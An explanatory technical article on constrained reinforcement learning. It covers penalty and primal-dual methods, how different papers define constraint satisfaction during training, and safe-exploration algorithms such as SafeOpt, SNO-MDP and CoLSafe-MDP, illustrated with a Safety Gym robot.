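# Deep reinforcement learning with constraints guaranteed during training

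## What is constrained reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot or plays a game, learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, which counts undesirable events, and a limit on the total cost. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. For many purposes, it is enough for the finished network to stay within the limit. A stricter aim is to prove in advance that every network that chooses actions during training will also stay within it.

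AI safety researchers call the underlying problem safe exploration. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) called it arguably the most studied of the problems they listed. An agent must sometimes take actions whose consequences it does not understand in order to learn about them, and outside a video game some of those actions do damage. Common exploration rules pick actions at random or assume the best about unfamiliar ones, without trying to avoid danger. Engineers can hard-code an escape manoeuvre that takes over when a robot helicopter is near the ground, but this works only while they can list everything that might go wrong. Amodei and colleagues thought such a list was unlikely to be feasible for an agent that runs a power grid. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) discusses two accidents with self-driving vehicles in which US investigators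 focused less on the technical failures than on the lack of adequate safety measures around them, which a constraint on the agent's policy cannot fix.

Most successes of reinforcement learning come from simulators, where a crash does no harm. If an agent learns entirely in simulation, and the simulator is accurate enough that the final policy behaves the same way outside it, then only that policy matters, not the violations during training. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that many problems will not meet these conditions because there is no simulator or it is too crude, especially where people are part of the environment. Amodei and colleagues likewise expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, though an agent might first learn about danger in simulation and then explore cautiously.

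### States, actions, rewards and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, which for a robot might consist of its position, its speed and the locations of nearby obstacles. The agent picks an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In reinforcement learning the agent does not know P, so it must learn from the results of its actions.

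A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s. The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 so that later rewards count less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. J_r(π) is the average return over all the runs that π could produce, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes J_r(π).

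To improve a policy π, an algorithm has to identify which actions were better than usual. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the agent follows π. The action-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The advantage is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose a robot in some state turns left a third of the time, for an expected return of 12, and goes straight otherwise, for an expected return of 9. The value of the state is then 10, the advantage of turning left is +2, and that of going straight is −1, so the robot should turn left more often.

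When the policy is a neural network, its behaviour depends on the network's parameters θ. The networks in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) were fairly small by later standards, with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, but still had thousands of parameters. Learning means moving θ a small step along the policy gradient, the direction that raises J_r. Computing this direction exactly requires knowing P, so the algorithm lets the current policy act for a while, estimates the advantages from the results, and moves probability towards the actions that did better than average. It then repeats the process with the new policy. Training therefore produces a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on, each of which has to act in the environment before the next can exist.

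### Adding a budget

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost c for each step. J_c(π) is the average total cost of a run, just as J_r(π) is the average total reward, and the problem becomes:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is a budget that a human sets. A policy that meets the constraint is feasible. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). There can be several costs with a budget for each, but one is enough to show the difficulties.

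The running example is a small wheeled robot from OpenAI's benchmark suite *Safety Gym* (2019). It has to drive to a series of goal positions on a floor with circular hazard zones. It can drive through the zones, but each step inside one adds a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the layout changes each episode. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit d to 25, so the robot may spend an average of 2.5 per cent of its time in hazard zones. They summed the costs without discounting. With γ = 0.99, a hazard at step 500 would count for less than a hundredth of one at the start, and a limit of 25 would no longer mean 25 steps.

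Training takes 10 million steps, and the algorithm collects 30,000 of them before each update, so it runs about 330 policies in a row for 30 episodes each. Even if every policy used exactly its budget, the robot would spend 250,000 steps in hazard zones during training. The constraint limits harm only on average, so single episodes may exceed the budget, and whether that should count as safety is a separate question.

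If the transition probabilities P were known and the states few, a linear program could easily find the best feasible policy, because reward and cost both depend linearly on how often the policy takes each action in each state. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits Altman with this result and with the less obvious one that the best policy may have to act at random. For example, suppose the robot has only two routes, a direct one through the hazards with reward 20 and cost 40, and a detour with reward 10 and cost 0. Always going direct would exceed the budget of 25, while always taking the detour would leave it unused. The best feasible policy goes direct in a random 62.5 per cent of episodes, for an average cost of exactly 25 and an average reward of 16.25.

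### Why not simply punish the robot?

Another option is to subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the agent receives r − w·c at each step for a chosen weight w, and train it with any ordinary algorithm. In the toy example, the direct route is then worth 20 − 40w and the detour 10. The robot always goes direct and exceeds the cost limit if w is below 0.25, and always takes the detour if w is above 0.25. At exactly 0.25 the two routes are worth the same, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to settle on the best mixture of the two.

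Something similar happened in at least one experiment. In Ant-Circle, a task built by Achiam and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay within a region narrower than that circle. They trained the robot with several fixed penalty weights. With a weight of 1, it maximised reward and ran up massive costs, while with a weight of 5 it kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward. A designer could try weights in between, but each attempt is a complete training run, with all its violations. Ray and colleagues objected more generally that nobody can work out before running the algorithm which penalty weight corresponds to a given safety requirement. They added that even if a fixed weight produces an acceptable final policy, it doesn't ensure that the policies during training are acceptable.

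OpenAI illustrated constrained reinforcement learning with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine in advance, and reckless driving may be profitable if trips pay well enough. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Safety requirements generally have a point beyond which fewer hazards bring no meaningful gain, and a limit can express this but a fixed penalty per hazard cannot.

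A constraint does not help if its cost function is wrong. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning say that people still have to specify what they want, only now in the cost instead of the reward, and that a hand-written cost will leave out some of the things that matter. Ray and colleagues replied that people can teach a cost function by example or by comparison, just as they can teach a reward. They also conjectured that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. The reply is reasonable, but the critics are still right that any guarantee about J_c covers only the cost as somebody wrote it down or taught it.

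### The primal-dual method

The usual way to adjust the fine automatically is the primal-dual, or Lagrangian, method. It combines the objective and the constraint in one expression,

L(π, ν) = J_r(π) − ν(J_c(π) − d),

and alternates between two moves. The policy takes a step that increases L, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward r − ν·c. Then the weight ν, the Lagrange multiplier, takes a step of its own:

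ν ← max(0, ν + α(J_c − d)),

where α is a small learning rate. If the last policy overspent, the weight goes up. If it underspent, the weight goes down, though never below zero. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the weight as a price for violating the constraint. The method is popular partly because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, it takes only small changes to the code of a standard algorithm.

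Here are three updates for the wheeled robot, with d = 25, α = 0.01 and an initial weight of zero. The costs are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Policy | Weight in force while it was learning | Average cost per episode | Calculation | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, untrained | none | 15 | 0 + 0.01 × (15 − 25) = −0.1 | 0 |
| π₁ | 0 | 65 | 0 + 0.01 × (65 − 25) | 0.4 |
| π₂ | 0.4 | 85 | 0.4 + 0.01 × (85 − 25) | 1.0 |

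The untrained robot barely moves, so it stays within budget and the weight stays at zero. The next policy therefore learns with no penalty for entering hazard zones. It learns that driving straight at the goal earns reward, and it spends 65 steps per episode in hazard zones. The weight then rises, but too little, because the robot is also getting better at driving and covers more ground. By the time the weight reaches 1.0, two policies in a row have exceeded the budget over 60 episodes, and the robot has spent 3,000 more steps in hazard zones than the budget allowed. The rule could not have prevented this, because the weight responds only to violations that have already happened.

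Once the weight is high enough to bring the robot under budget, it starts to fall. If the next policy has a cost of 20, for example, the weight drops to 0.95, and it keeps falling as long as the robot stays under budget. According to *SGPC* (2026), the reward term eventually dominates again and may push the policy back out of the safe set, so violations recur around the boundary.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, gave a neat explanation in terms of control engineering. Apart from the floor at zero, the weight is just α times the sum of all past overspending and underspending. Engineers call this integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller tends to swing back and forth, with the correction a quarter of a cycle behind the error. In one of their training runs, with a four-legged robot and a cost limit of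 200, cost and weight did exactly this all through training. The mathematics is much older. Write x for the policy parameters and g(x) for the amount by which the cost misses its target. In continuous time, and with the constraint as an equality, the two update rules combine into

ẍ + Aẋ + α g(x)∇g(x) = 0,

the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the parameters back towards the boundary of the feasible set, while the matrix A, which depends on the curvature of reward and cost, supplies the friction. Platt and Barr showed in 1988 that the system settles on a solution that satisfies the constraint if A is positive definite (roughly, if there is friction in every direction), and noted that it is prone to oscillate on the way there. With a neural network, nothing ensures that A has this property.

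Achiam and colleagues tried starting with a very high weight of 1,000 and letting it come down, on two tasks with a simple point-shaped robot. The constraint held, but the robot could lose much of its reward. They also doubted that this would work in general, because a weight that has come down may be too low for what the agent learns next. In their Ant-Circle example, the robot trained with the primal-dual method roughly kept to its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. The cost then rose sharply, and the weight didn't increase fast enough to keep up.

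Better controllers reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Stooke and colleagues added a term for the current excess and one for its trend, so that the weight reacts sooner, and this damped the oscillations considerably. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the remaining violations in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. On a simulated task in which a car pushes a box, the plain method combined with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, was over its limit about 68 per cent of the time during training. The controller of Stooke and colleagues brought this down to 62 per cent, and a new one, which also estimates outside disturbances and cancels them, to 42 per cent. On a racing-car task the figures were 81, 72 and 47 per cent. The researchers were promoting the new controller, and the results vary between runs by 10 to 25 percentage points.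 The new controller also deliberately relaxes the limit early in training, starting from the policy's current cost and tightening gradually to d.

In tests by Ray and colleagues, primal-dual methods enforced the limit more or less reliably by the end of training, and under suitable assumptions they provably converge to a feasible policy. But Stooke and colleagues observe that the proofs rely on the weight changing more slowly than the policy, which implies that many infeasible policies may come first. Ideally, Stooke and colleagues would solve a stricter problem than the CMDP: maximise J_r(π_k), subject to J_c(π_m) ≤ d for every m from 0 to k. An algorithm that guarantees this has to bound the cost of each new policy before that policy acts, using data collected by earlier policies. Achiam and colleagues describe such off-policy evaluation as a known difficulty, and they developed constrained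 policy optimization to try to get around it.

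## What does it mean to satisfy a constraint during learning?

Researchers mean several things by safety during training, and the requirement that J_c(π_m) ≤ d for every policy π_m is only one of them. Their claims differ in scope, timing, and certainty. The limit may apply to the average cost of an episode, to the chance of reaching an unsafe state, or to every state. It may hold only at the end of training, on average over training, or for each policy that acts. It may hold with certainty, with probability 1 − δ, or only in expectation.

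### What the limit applies to

An expected-cost constraint limits only the average, so a policy can satisfy it and still have a disastrous episode occasionally. If the limit is 1, a policy is feasible even if one episode in a hundred has a cost of 100, as long as the other 99 have no cost. The wheeled robot, with its budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, could avoid every hazard for 39 episodes, spend all of the fortieth inside one, and still meet its budget. This may be fine if the hazard is mud that wears out the tyres, but not if a long stay in it destroys the robot.

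*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing the constraint. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. An almost-sure budget limits the actual cost of each episode instead of the average. A statewise constraint applies to every step. Another formulation limits the cost at every step, but only in expectation, so it is less strict than it sounds. With a limit of 0.01 per step, each of the robot's 1,000 steps could be unsafe in 1% of episodes, for an average of 10 unsafe steps per episode.

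Some of these limits imply others. The probability that an episode contains an unsafe state is never larger than the expected number of unsafe states in it. An algorithm for expected costs can therefore enforce a chance constraint of 1 per cent if the designer sets the budget to 0.01 unsafe steps per episode. The usual budget of 25 gives no useful bound, since a probability cannot exceed 1. The converted budget can also rule out policies that satisfy the chance constraint. For example, a robot that enters a hazard in one episode out of 200 and stays there for 100 steps has a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, which is within the chance constraint. But it averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, which is 50 times the converted budget.

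An almost-sure budget can also become a limit on each step if the agent tracks its remaining budget. The cost of each step must not exceed what remains, so a robot that has used 24 of its 25 allowed hazard steps may be in a hazard zone for only one more step.

The right constraint depends on the harm. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that can suffer irreversible damage if the torque exceeds its limit even once, which calls for a statewise constraint. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, point to a drone that can safely draw a lot of power for a moment but must not drain its battery. The almost-sure budget fits the drone best. A limit on every step would be needlessly strict, and an expected-cost constraint would keep only the average flight within the battery's capacity, so some flights could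 still end in a crash. Wachi and colleagues note that policies under constraints like the almost-sure budget usually earn less reward.

### When the limit applies

Many proofs cover only the end of training. Wachi and colleagues classified more than 40 works by whether their safety guarantees hold during training or only after convergence. Of the 17 that learn by acting under a limit on expected total cost, they credited only one, the DOPE algorithm, with a guarantee during training. They credited seven of the eight works with a fixed almost-sure limit on every step with such a guarantee. They also counted methods that learn from a fixed set of old data as safe during training, which is true only because those agents do not explore.

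Other proofs cover training as a whole. Suppose an algorithm runs three policies for one episode each, with expected costs of 10, 40 and 10 and a budget of 25. The average is 20, which is within the budget. But the second policy exceeded it by 15. Whether this counts as a violation depends on which of two sums the researchers use:

signed violation = Σ (J_c(π_k) − d)

strong violation = Σ max(0, J_c(π_k) − d)

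The signed sum is −15 + 15 − 15 = −15, so by this measure there is no violation. The strong sum counts only the excess, so it is 15. Letting violations cancel makes sense for something like electricity, where a cheap month makes up for an expensive one, but not for collisions.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, warn that the average violation can be zero even when such overshoots occur. They distinguish algorithms that bring the average violation close to zero, those that bring it to exactly zero, those whose last policy is feasible, and those that keep every policy feasible. They use the term "safe exploration" only for the last group.

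### What "zero violation" means in theory papers

In several papers, "zero violation" refers to the signed sum. Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, introduced Triple-Q, which they believed to be the first algorithm of its kind to achieve zero violation without a simulator or a learned model of the environment. It is a primal-dual method that aims for slightly more safety than the constraint requires. The bound on the signed sum has positive terms for learning errors and a negative term from this margin. With enough episodes, the negative term outweighs the positive ones, and the total falls to zero or below.

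The number of episodes K has to be very large. The main condition is

K ≥ (16 √(S A H⁶ ι³) / σ)⁵,

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, and σ the margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraint. The factor ι is 128 times a logarithm that grows with K. Even for a trivial problem with one state, one action, one step and the largest possible margin, the condition works out at more than 10³⁶ episodes. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm may do far better in practice. Still, the theorem promises nothing about any particular episode, however long the training lasts.

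Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, present an algorithm that comes within ε of the best reward using on the order of 1/ε² samples, far fewer than the 1/ε⁵ they cite as the earlier requirement. They also tighten the constraint, and the algorithm outputs the average of all the solutions it passed through. But it learns from a generative model, a simulator that returns a next state for any given state and action. "Zero violation" refers to the finished policy, and the proof does not cover an agent that has to learn by acting in the real environment.

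Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, state in their abstract that they tighten the problem so that the constraints are never violated. A footnote adds that "an agent can violate constraints in the initial learning periods", and that zero should be read as O(1/T). The average violation per step over T steps therefore shrinks at least in proportion to 1/T, so the total stays below some constant however long the agent runs. This is a much weaker guarantee than the abstract alone suggests. Their agent runs indefinitely, without separate episodes, so a long-run average is a natural measure. They objected to averaging across episodes because it lets the cost oscillate around the limit.

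This usage continues in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), which adds up the differences from the budget across episodes, then sets the total to zero if it is negative. Exceeding the budget in one episode can therefore be offset by staying under it in another.

### Strong violation

Strong violation rules out this cancellation. Zuo, Wang and He (2026) argue for using it in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*. They give two examples. In power grids, each overload adds thermal or mechanical stress, and in automated anaesthesia, a few severe errors may do irreversible harm. For the earlier methods they compare, the bound on strong violation grows with the number of episodes T, at rates between √T and T^0.93. After a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^0.93 is about 380,000, before constant factors.

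Their own algorithm, FlexDOME, stops almost all of this growth. It is a primal-dual method that tightens the limit by a safety margin, which shrinks as t^(−1/6) in episode t. To damp the usual oscillations, it also adds terms that favour randomised policies and small weights. In the proof, the errors from the starting point and from the updates shrink faster than the margin. The errors from limited data and from the damping shrink about as fast as the margin, so Zuo and colleagues make it large enough to cover them. From some episode onwards, the margin exceeds the total error and the excess is zero.

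With probability at least 1 − δ, the total strong violation is therefore Õ(1), a constant apart from logarithmic factors. In exchange, the regret, the total reward lost compared with the best feasible policy, may grow as T^(5/6), whereas some other algorithms achieve √T. A second theorem shows that if the designer picks a tolerance ε and sets the algorithm's parameters to match, then after roughly ε⁻⁴ log(1/ε) episodes the current policy satisfies the constraint exactly and its reward is within about ε of the best feasible policy's.

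A constant bound on total violation can still be large. FlexDOME starts from a policy that picks every action with equal probability, which is not guaranteed to be feasible. The proof counts the maximum violation, H, for every episode before a certain point. The formula for that point includes a factor of H⁹, and for five-step episodes that factor alone is about two million.

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on small random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode. It kept violations close to zero in every episode, while two other primal-dual methods oscillated and accumulated more and more violations. However, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the safety margin by 10⁻⁵ for these tests because the theoretical margin was too conservative. The results are good evidence for the design, but the version tested lacked the margin that the proof relies on.

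### Every policy, every episode

The strictest requirement over time is that each policy be feasible before it acts. Kitamura and colleagues call this episode-wise safety, which means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, J_c(π_k) ≤ d for every episode k from 1 to K. This adds a confidence level to the condition that Stooke and colleagues wanted.

Their algorithm estimates reward optimistically and safety pessimistically. Before each episode, it searches for the smallest weight on safety that yields a policy satisfying the constraint in the worst case consistent with the data. If even the largest weight doesn't yield one, the agent uses a safe baseline policy. Using the baseline too often would sacrifice reward, but Kitamura and colleagues prove that the number of such episodes grows only logarithmically with K. The proof assumes that the environment's transition probabilities are linear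 in known features, which is much more restrictive than modeling them with a neural network.

Even episode-wise safety limits only the expected cost of each episode, so individual episodes can still exceed the budget. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) analyses a method that randomly chooses either the safe baseline or a new policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Suppose the budget is 25, the baseline's expected cost is at most 5, and the worst-case estimate for the new policy is 65. The method picks the baseline with probability (65 − 25)/(65 − 5), or two thirds. The expected cost of the mixture is then at most ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 65 = 25, which satisfies the constraint. But a third of such episodes run the new policy, whose expected cost may be as high as 65. This lets the agent learn about new policies before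 it knows that they are safe, but makes the method a poor choice where a single episode could do serious harm, such as when introducing a robot to a hospital ward.

Researchers also differ in what they mean by "hard". Zuo and Stradi use "hard constraints" for limits that hold in every episode. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026), from the same month, uses "hard constraint violation" for the strong sum. Its bound on that sum grows as √K, so a hundred times as many episodes allows a total ten times as large.

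### How sure the guarantee is

A guarantee can involve two different probabilities. A chance constraint allows the policy to fail up to a set fraction of the time when it acts. The guarantee itself can also be wrong if the algorithm happens to learn from unrepresentative data, so it is stated to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence level.

Even a small chance of failure per episode adds up over training. If each episode has a 1 per cent chance of failure, 1,000 episodes will produce about 10 failures on average, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 23,000. The wheeled robot trains for about 10,000 episodes, so at this rate it would fail about 100 times. For a 99 per cent chance of no failures in 1,000 episodes, the failure rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 per episode.

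Ni and Kamgarpour's definition applies the confidence level to all constraints and policies jointly, so that, with the stated probability, all policies in the sequence are feasible together. A separate 99 per cent guarantee for each policy is much weaker. Over the robot's 330 policies, about three of the guarantees would fail, and if the failures were independent, the chance that none did would be under 4 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole run, it is enough to allow each policy a failure chance of 0.05/330, or about 0.015 per cent. This stricter requirement affects the results less than it might seem, because the failure probability δ usually appears in these proofs only inside a logarithm. If the joint guarantee does fail, it doesn't limit how large the violation is or how early it comes.

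A guarantee in expectation is weaker still, because it averages over whole training runs. Nine runs could each finish 5 below the limit and a tenth could finish 45 above it, and the average violation would be zero. Someone who trains a single robot gets only one of those runs. Wei and colleagues prove their zero-violation result both in expectation and with high probability, but both versions use the signed sum.

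### The kinds of guarantee

In the table, d is the budget, p is the permitted failure rate per episode, and δ is the chance that a guarantee fails over the whole run. The first five guarantees can hold with probability 1 − δ or, more weakly, in expectation over training runs, though episode-wise safety and the chance constraint normally come with a confidence level. All of them depend on their assumptions.

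| Guarantee | What it promises | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible at convergence | The final or averaged policy has expected cost of at most d, sometimes with a small error | Any number of infeasible policies during training |
| Zero signed violation | The expected costs of all policies average at most d over training | Infeasible policies, if cheaper ones make up for them |
| Bounded strong violation | The total excess over d stays below a constant or grows slowly | Infeasible policies, usually early in training, up to that total |
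| Episode-wise safety | Every policy that acts has expected cost of at most d | Single episodes far above d |
| Chance constraint on every policy | Each episode has at most probability p of reaching an unsafe state | About 1,000 × p failures in 1,000 episodes |
| Almost-sure budget | The actual cost of every episode is at most d | Unsafe steps in every episode, up to a cost of d |
| Statewise safety with confidence 1 − δ | With probability 1 − δ, the agent enters no unsafe state in the whole run | Any number of unsafe states, with probability δ |
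| Statewise safety with certainty | The agent never enters an unsafe state | No unsafe states |

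## What must be known before learning starts?

Any guarantee that holds from the first episode depends on something the designer knew beforehand. Suppose the wheeled robot earns 10 per episode on the open floor and could earn 20 by taking a tunnel it has never entered. The tunnel is harmless in environment A but contains a pit in environment B. The environments are otherwise identical, so the robot cannot tell them apart until it enters the tunnel. A robot that enters violates the constraint in B, while one that never enters earns 10 less than it could in every episode in A, however long it trains.

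Acting at random doesn't solve this problem. Until the robot first enters the tunnel, its data look the same in A and B, so its chance of ever entering is also the same. If it must be safe in B with 95 per cent probability over the whole run, it can enter in at most 5 per cent of runs. In A, it therefore misses the better route in at least 95 per cent of runs. More data from the open floor won't help without an assumption about how the floor relates to the tunnel.

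*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) points out that an agent without any safety information cannot certify even its starting state as safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls safety "generally ill-posed" without prior knowledge, because certifying any policy requires assuming some structure in the unknown environment.

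Researchers have used several kinds of prior knowledge, usually in combination.

| Prior knowledge | What it would do for the robot at the tunnel |
|---|---|
| A safe baseline policy | It can always fall back on driving around the open floor |
| Known dynamics | It knows which actions lead into the tunnel and whether it can reverse out |
| A smoothness bound | A reading at the entrance limits how dangerous the first metre inside can be |
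| A safe set of starting states | It has somewhere to take its first readings |
| A rough model with a known maximum error | It may enter if even the worst environment that fits the model has no pit |
| Related training tasks | It arrives with policies that worked in similar buildings, including one that was safe in all of them |

Vignola and colleagues, for example, start from a rough model and a bound on its error. They also assume that at least one policy stays below the budget by some margin in every environment within that bound. The model can come from old data or a simulator, but someone still has to bound its error.

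### From one reading to a safe region

A smoothness bound is the simplest way to draw conclusions about places the agent has not visited. Give each state s a safety score g(s), where higher is safer, and require the score to stay at or above a threshold h. The score is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if it never changes by more than L per metre. A reading at s′ then limits how low the score can be at any other state s:

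g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L × distance(s, s′).

Suppose the robot measures a score of 3, the threshold is 1 and L is 1 per metre. A cell x metres away has a score of at least 3 − x, so every cell within 2 metres is safe. The robot can drive to the edge of this circle and take another reading. If the score there is 2.5, it can certify every cell within 1.5 metres of that point. If the score is exactly 1, it cannot certify any new cells from there.

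Sensor noise shrinks the circle. If a reading of 3 could be wrong by 0.5, the robot has to assume 2.5, and the radius falls to 1.5 metres. A larger L also shrinks it. With an L of 2 per metre, an exact reading of 3 certifies only 1 metre. The designer has to supply L, and if it is too small, the robot could certify unsafe cells.

The method can also get stuck unnecessarily. If cells are 1 metre apart and the robot's best score is 1.8, it can certify only 0.8 metres, which doesn't reach the next cell. The robot also can't reach safe ground on the far side of an unsafe strip unless there is a safe way round.

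### Getting there and back

Yanan Sui and colleagues used smoothness this way in SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm. It models the unknown function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point, and tries only inputs that are safe with high probability. As Murali and colleagues explain, SafeOpt can try any input certified as safe next, whatever it tried before. This works for adjusting a machine's settings, but a robot has to travel to each place it tests.

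Later algorithms therefore also require a state to be reachable, meaning the agent can get there through certified states, and returnable, meaning it can get back. For example, a rover might be able to roll off a ledge onto flat, safe ground but not climb back up. If the only other way out crosses ground it cannot certify, it is stranded. An aircraft with no certified way out would be in greater danger because it cannot stop and wait.

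Akifumi Wachi and Yanan Sui's SNO-MDP algorithm, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), has the agent first explore to find out where it is safe, then look for reward within the region it has certified. Its main drawback is computing time, because the time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings. Twice as many readings take about eight times as long.

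Murali and colleagues' CoLSafe-MDP algorithm replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby readings for each cell. A new reading changes only the averages of nearby cells, so the time per update doesn't grow as readings accumulate.

CoLSafe-MDP keeps two maps. The pessimistic safe set contains the states that are safe even if every score is as low as the data allow, and the agent travels only within this set. The optimistic safe set contains the states that could still turn out to be safe. Both sets include only states that are reachable and returnable. At each round the agent:

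1. lists the certified states from which one action leads to a state that is in the optimistic set but not yet in the pessimistic one;
2. picks the state on this list whose safety score is most uncertain;
3. drives there by the shortest certified path, takes a reading and updates both sets.

If the list is empty, the agent goes to the certified state with the highest uncertainty instead. Exploration ends when the uncertainty is below a chosen level throughout the pessimistic set. The agent then pursues reward without leaving that set.

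By the safety theorem, the agent never enters an unsafe state, with probability at least 1 − δ, which is the second-strongest guarantee in the table at the end of the previous section. The proof is by induction. The starting states are safe by assumption. If every state certified so far is safe and the error bounds are correct, the smoothness bound ensures that each newly certified state is safe too. The error bounds hold for all cells and all times together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the total chance of failure stays at most δ however long the agent explores.

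The assumptions are strong, though. The agent must know exactly where each action leads, and actions cannot have random outcomes, so the theorem doesn't cover a rover whose wheels slip on loose sand. The agent must also know the noise level of its sensors, a safe set of starting states, and L. The number of states must be finite. These assumptions are reasonable for a robot on a well-surveyed grid, but not for one that learns to walk.

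More readings reduce the noise but not the error from averaging over cells with different scores. In the experiments, L was 0.08 and the averaging radius was 1. With those settings and a 20-by-20 grid, the formula gives an error bound of about 0.33 after one reading, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. The bound never falls below 0.08. This minimum also limits the second theorem, which bounds the reward lost compared with the best policy in the safe region. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Murali and colleagues used, the bound on that loss is always above 16, where a reward of 1 at every step would total 100.

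The theorem on exploration time gives an even looser limit. For an error bound of 0.1, it allows nearly 1.5 million moves on the same grid when every cell is safe. Murali and colleagues describe this limit as a worst case in which a reading gives no information about neighbouring cells, and their tests took far fewer moves.

CoLSafe-MDP was tested on a 40-by-40-cell map of Martian terrain made from satellite images. Slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe, which ruled out a sixth of the map. CoLSafe-MDP committed no violations, while a version of SNO-MDP committed one. CoLSafe-MDP also explored in 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP, and its final policy had an average reward of 0.98, compared with 0.57.

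Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 states as safe, compared with 674 for SNO-MDP. This map has only 1,600 cells, about 1,330 of them safe, so 1,979 can't be a count of its cells. The comparison is also uneven because this version of SNO-MDP deliberately stops expanding once the best policy leads back into the certified region. The speed advantage is more convincing because it follows from the design and also appeared on random grids. But a single map without violations is little evidence for a 95 per cent guarantee, and the experiment doesn't show that real slopes vary as gently as L implies.

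### What a baseline policy buys

A safe baseline policy helps in a different way, and how much it helps depends on the type of constraint. Suppose the wheeled robot has a baseline that costs 15 per episode on average, with the usual budget of 25 and a worst possible cost of 1,000. As in the method that Zuo and Stradi analysed, it chooses at random before each episode, here with probability p for an arbitrary new policy. The expected cost is within budget if

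1,000p + 15(1 − p) ≤ 25, so p ≤ 10/985, or about 1 per cent.

The robot can therefore run about 100 of its 10,000 training episodes with no restrictions. It needs no information about the new policy, because the calculation already uses the worst-case cost. However, it must choose those episodes at random. If it instead ran a new policy in every hundredth episode, the policy for that episode could have an expected cost of 1,000.

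This solves the tunnel problem for an expected-cost constraint. The robot can enter the tunnel in 1 per cent of episodes, and even if there is a pit, the expected cost of every episode stays within budget. As it gathers data, it can replace the worst-case cost of 1,000 with a smaller upper bound. Once it knows that the new policy costs at most 65, it can use that policy in 20 per cent of episodes, and once it knows that the cost is at most 35, it can do so in half of them. These proportions depend on the gap between the baseline's cost and the budget of 25, so a baseline that costs exactly 25 leaves no room for untested policies.

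Under a statewise constraint, however, entering the pit even once is a violation. To keep the total chance of a violation below 5 per cent over 10,000 episodes, the robot would have to limit its chance of entering the tunnel to about 5 in a million per episode, so it would probably never enter. The robot can still collect data by following the baseline, but it needs other knowledge, such as a smoothness bound or a model, to go beyond what the baseline does.

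### Algorithms that start from a baseline

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into an algorithm called OptPess-LP, which works for a finite number of states and actions. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, but it does know one policy whose expected cost c₀ is strictly below the budget d. The main version also assumes that the agent knows c₀, though the paper shows how to relax this.

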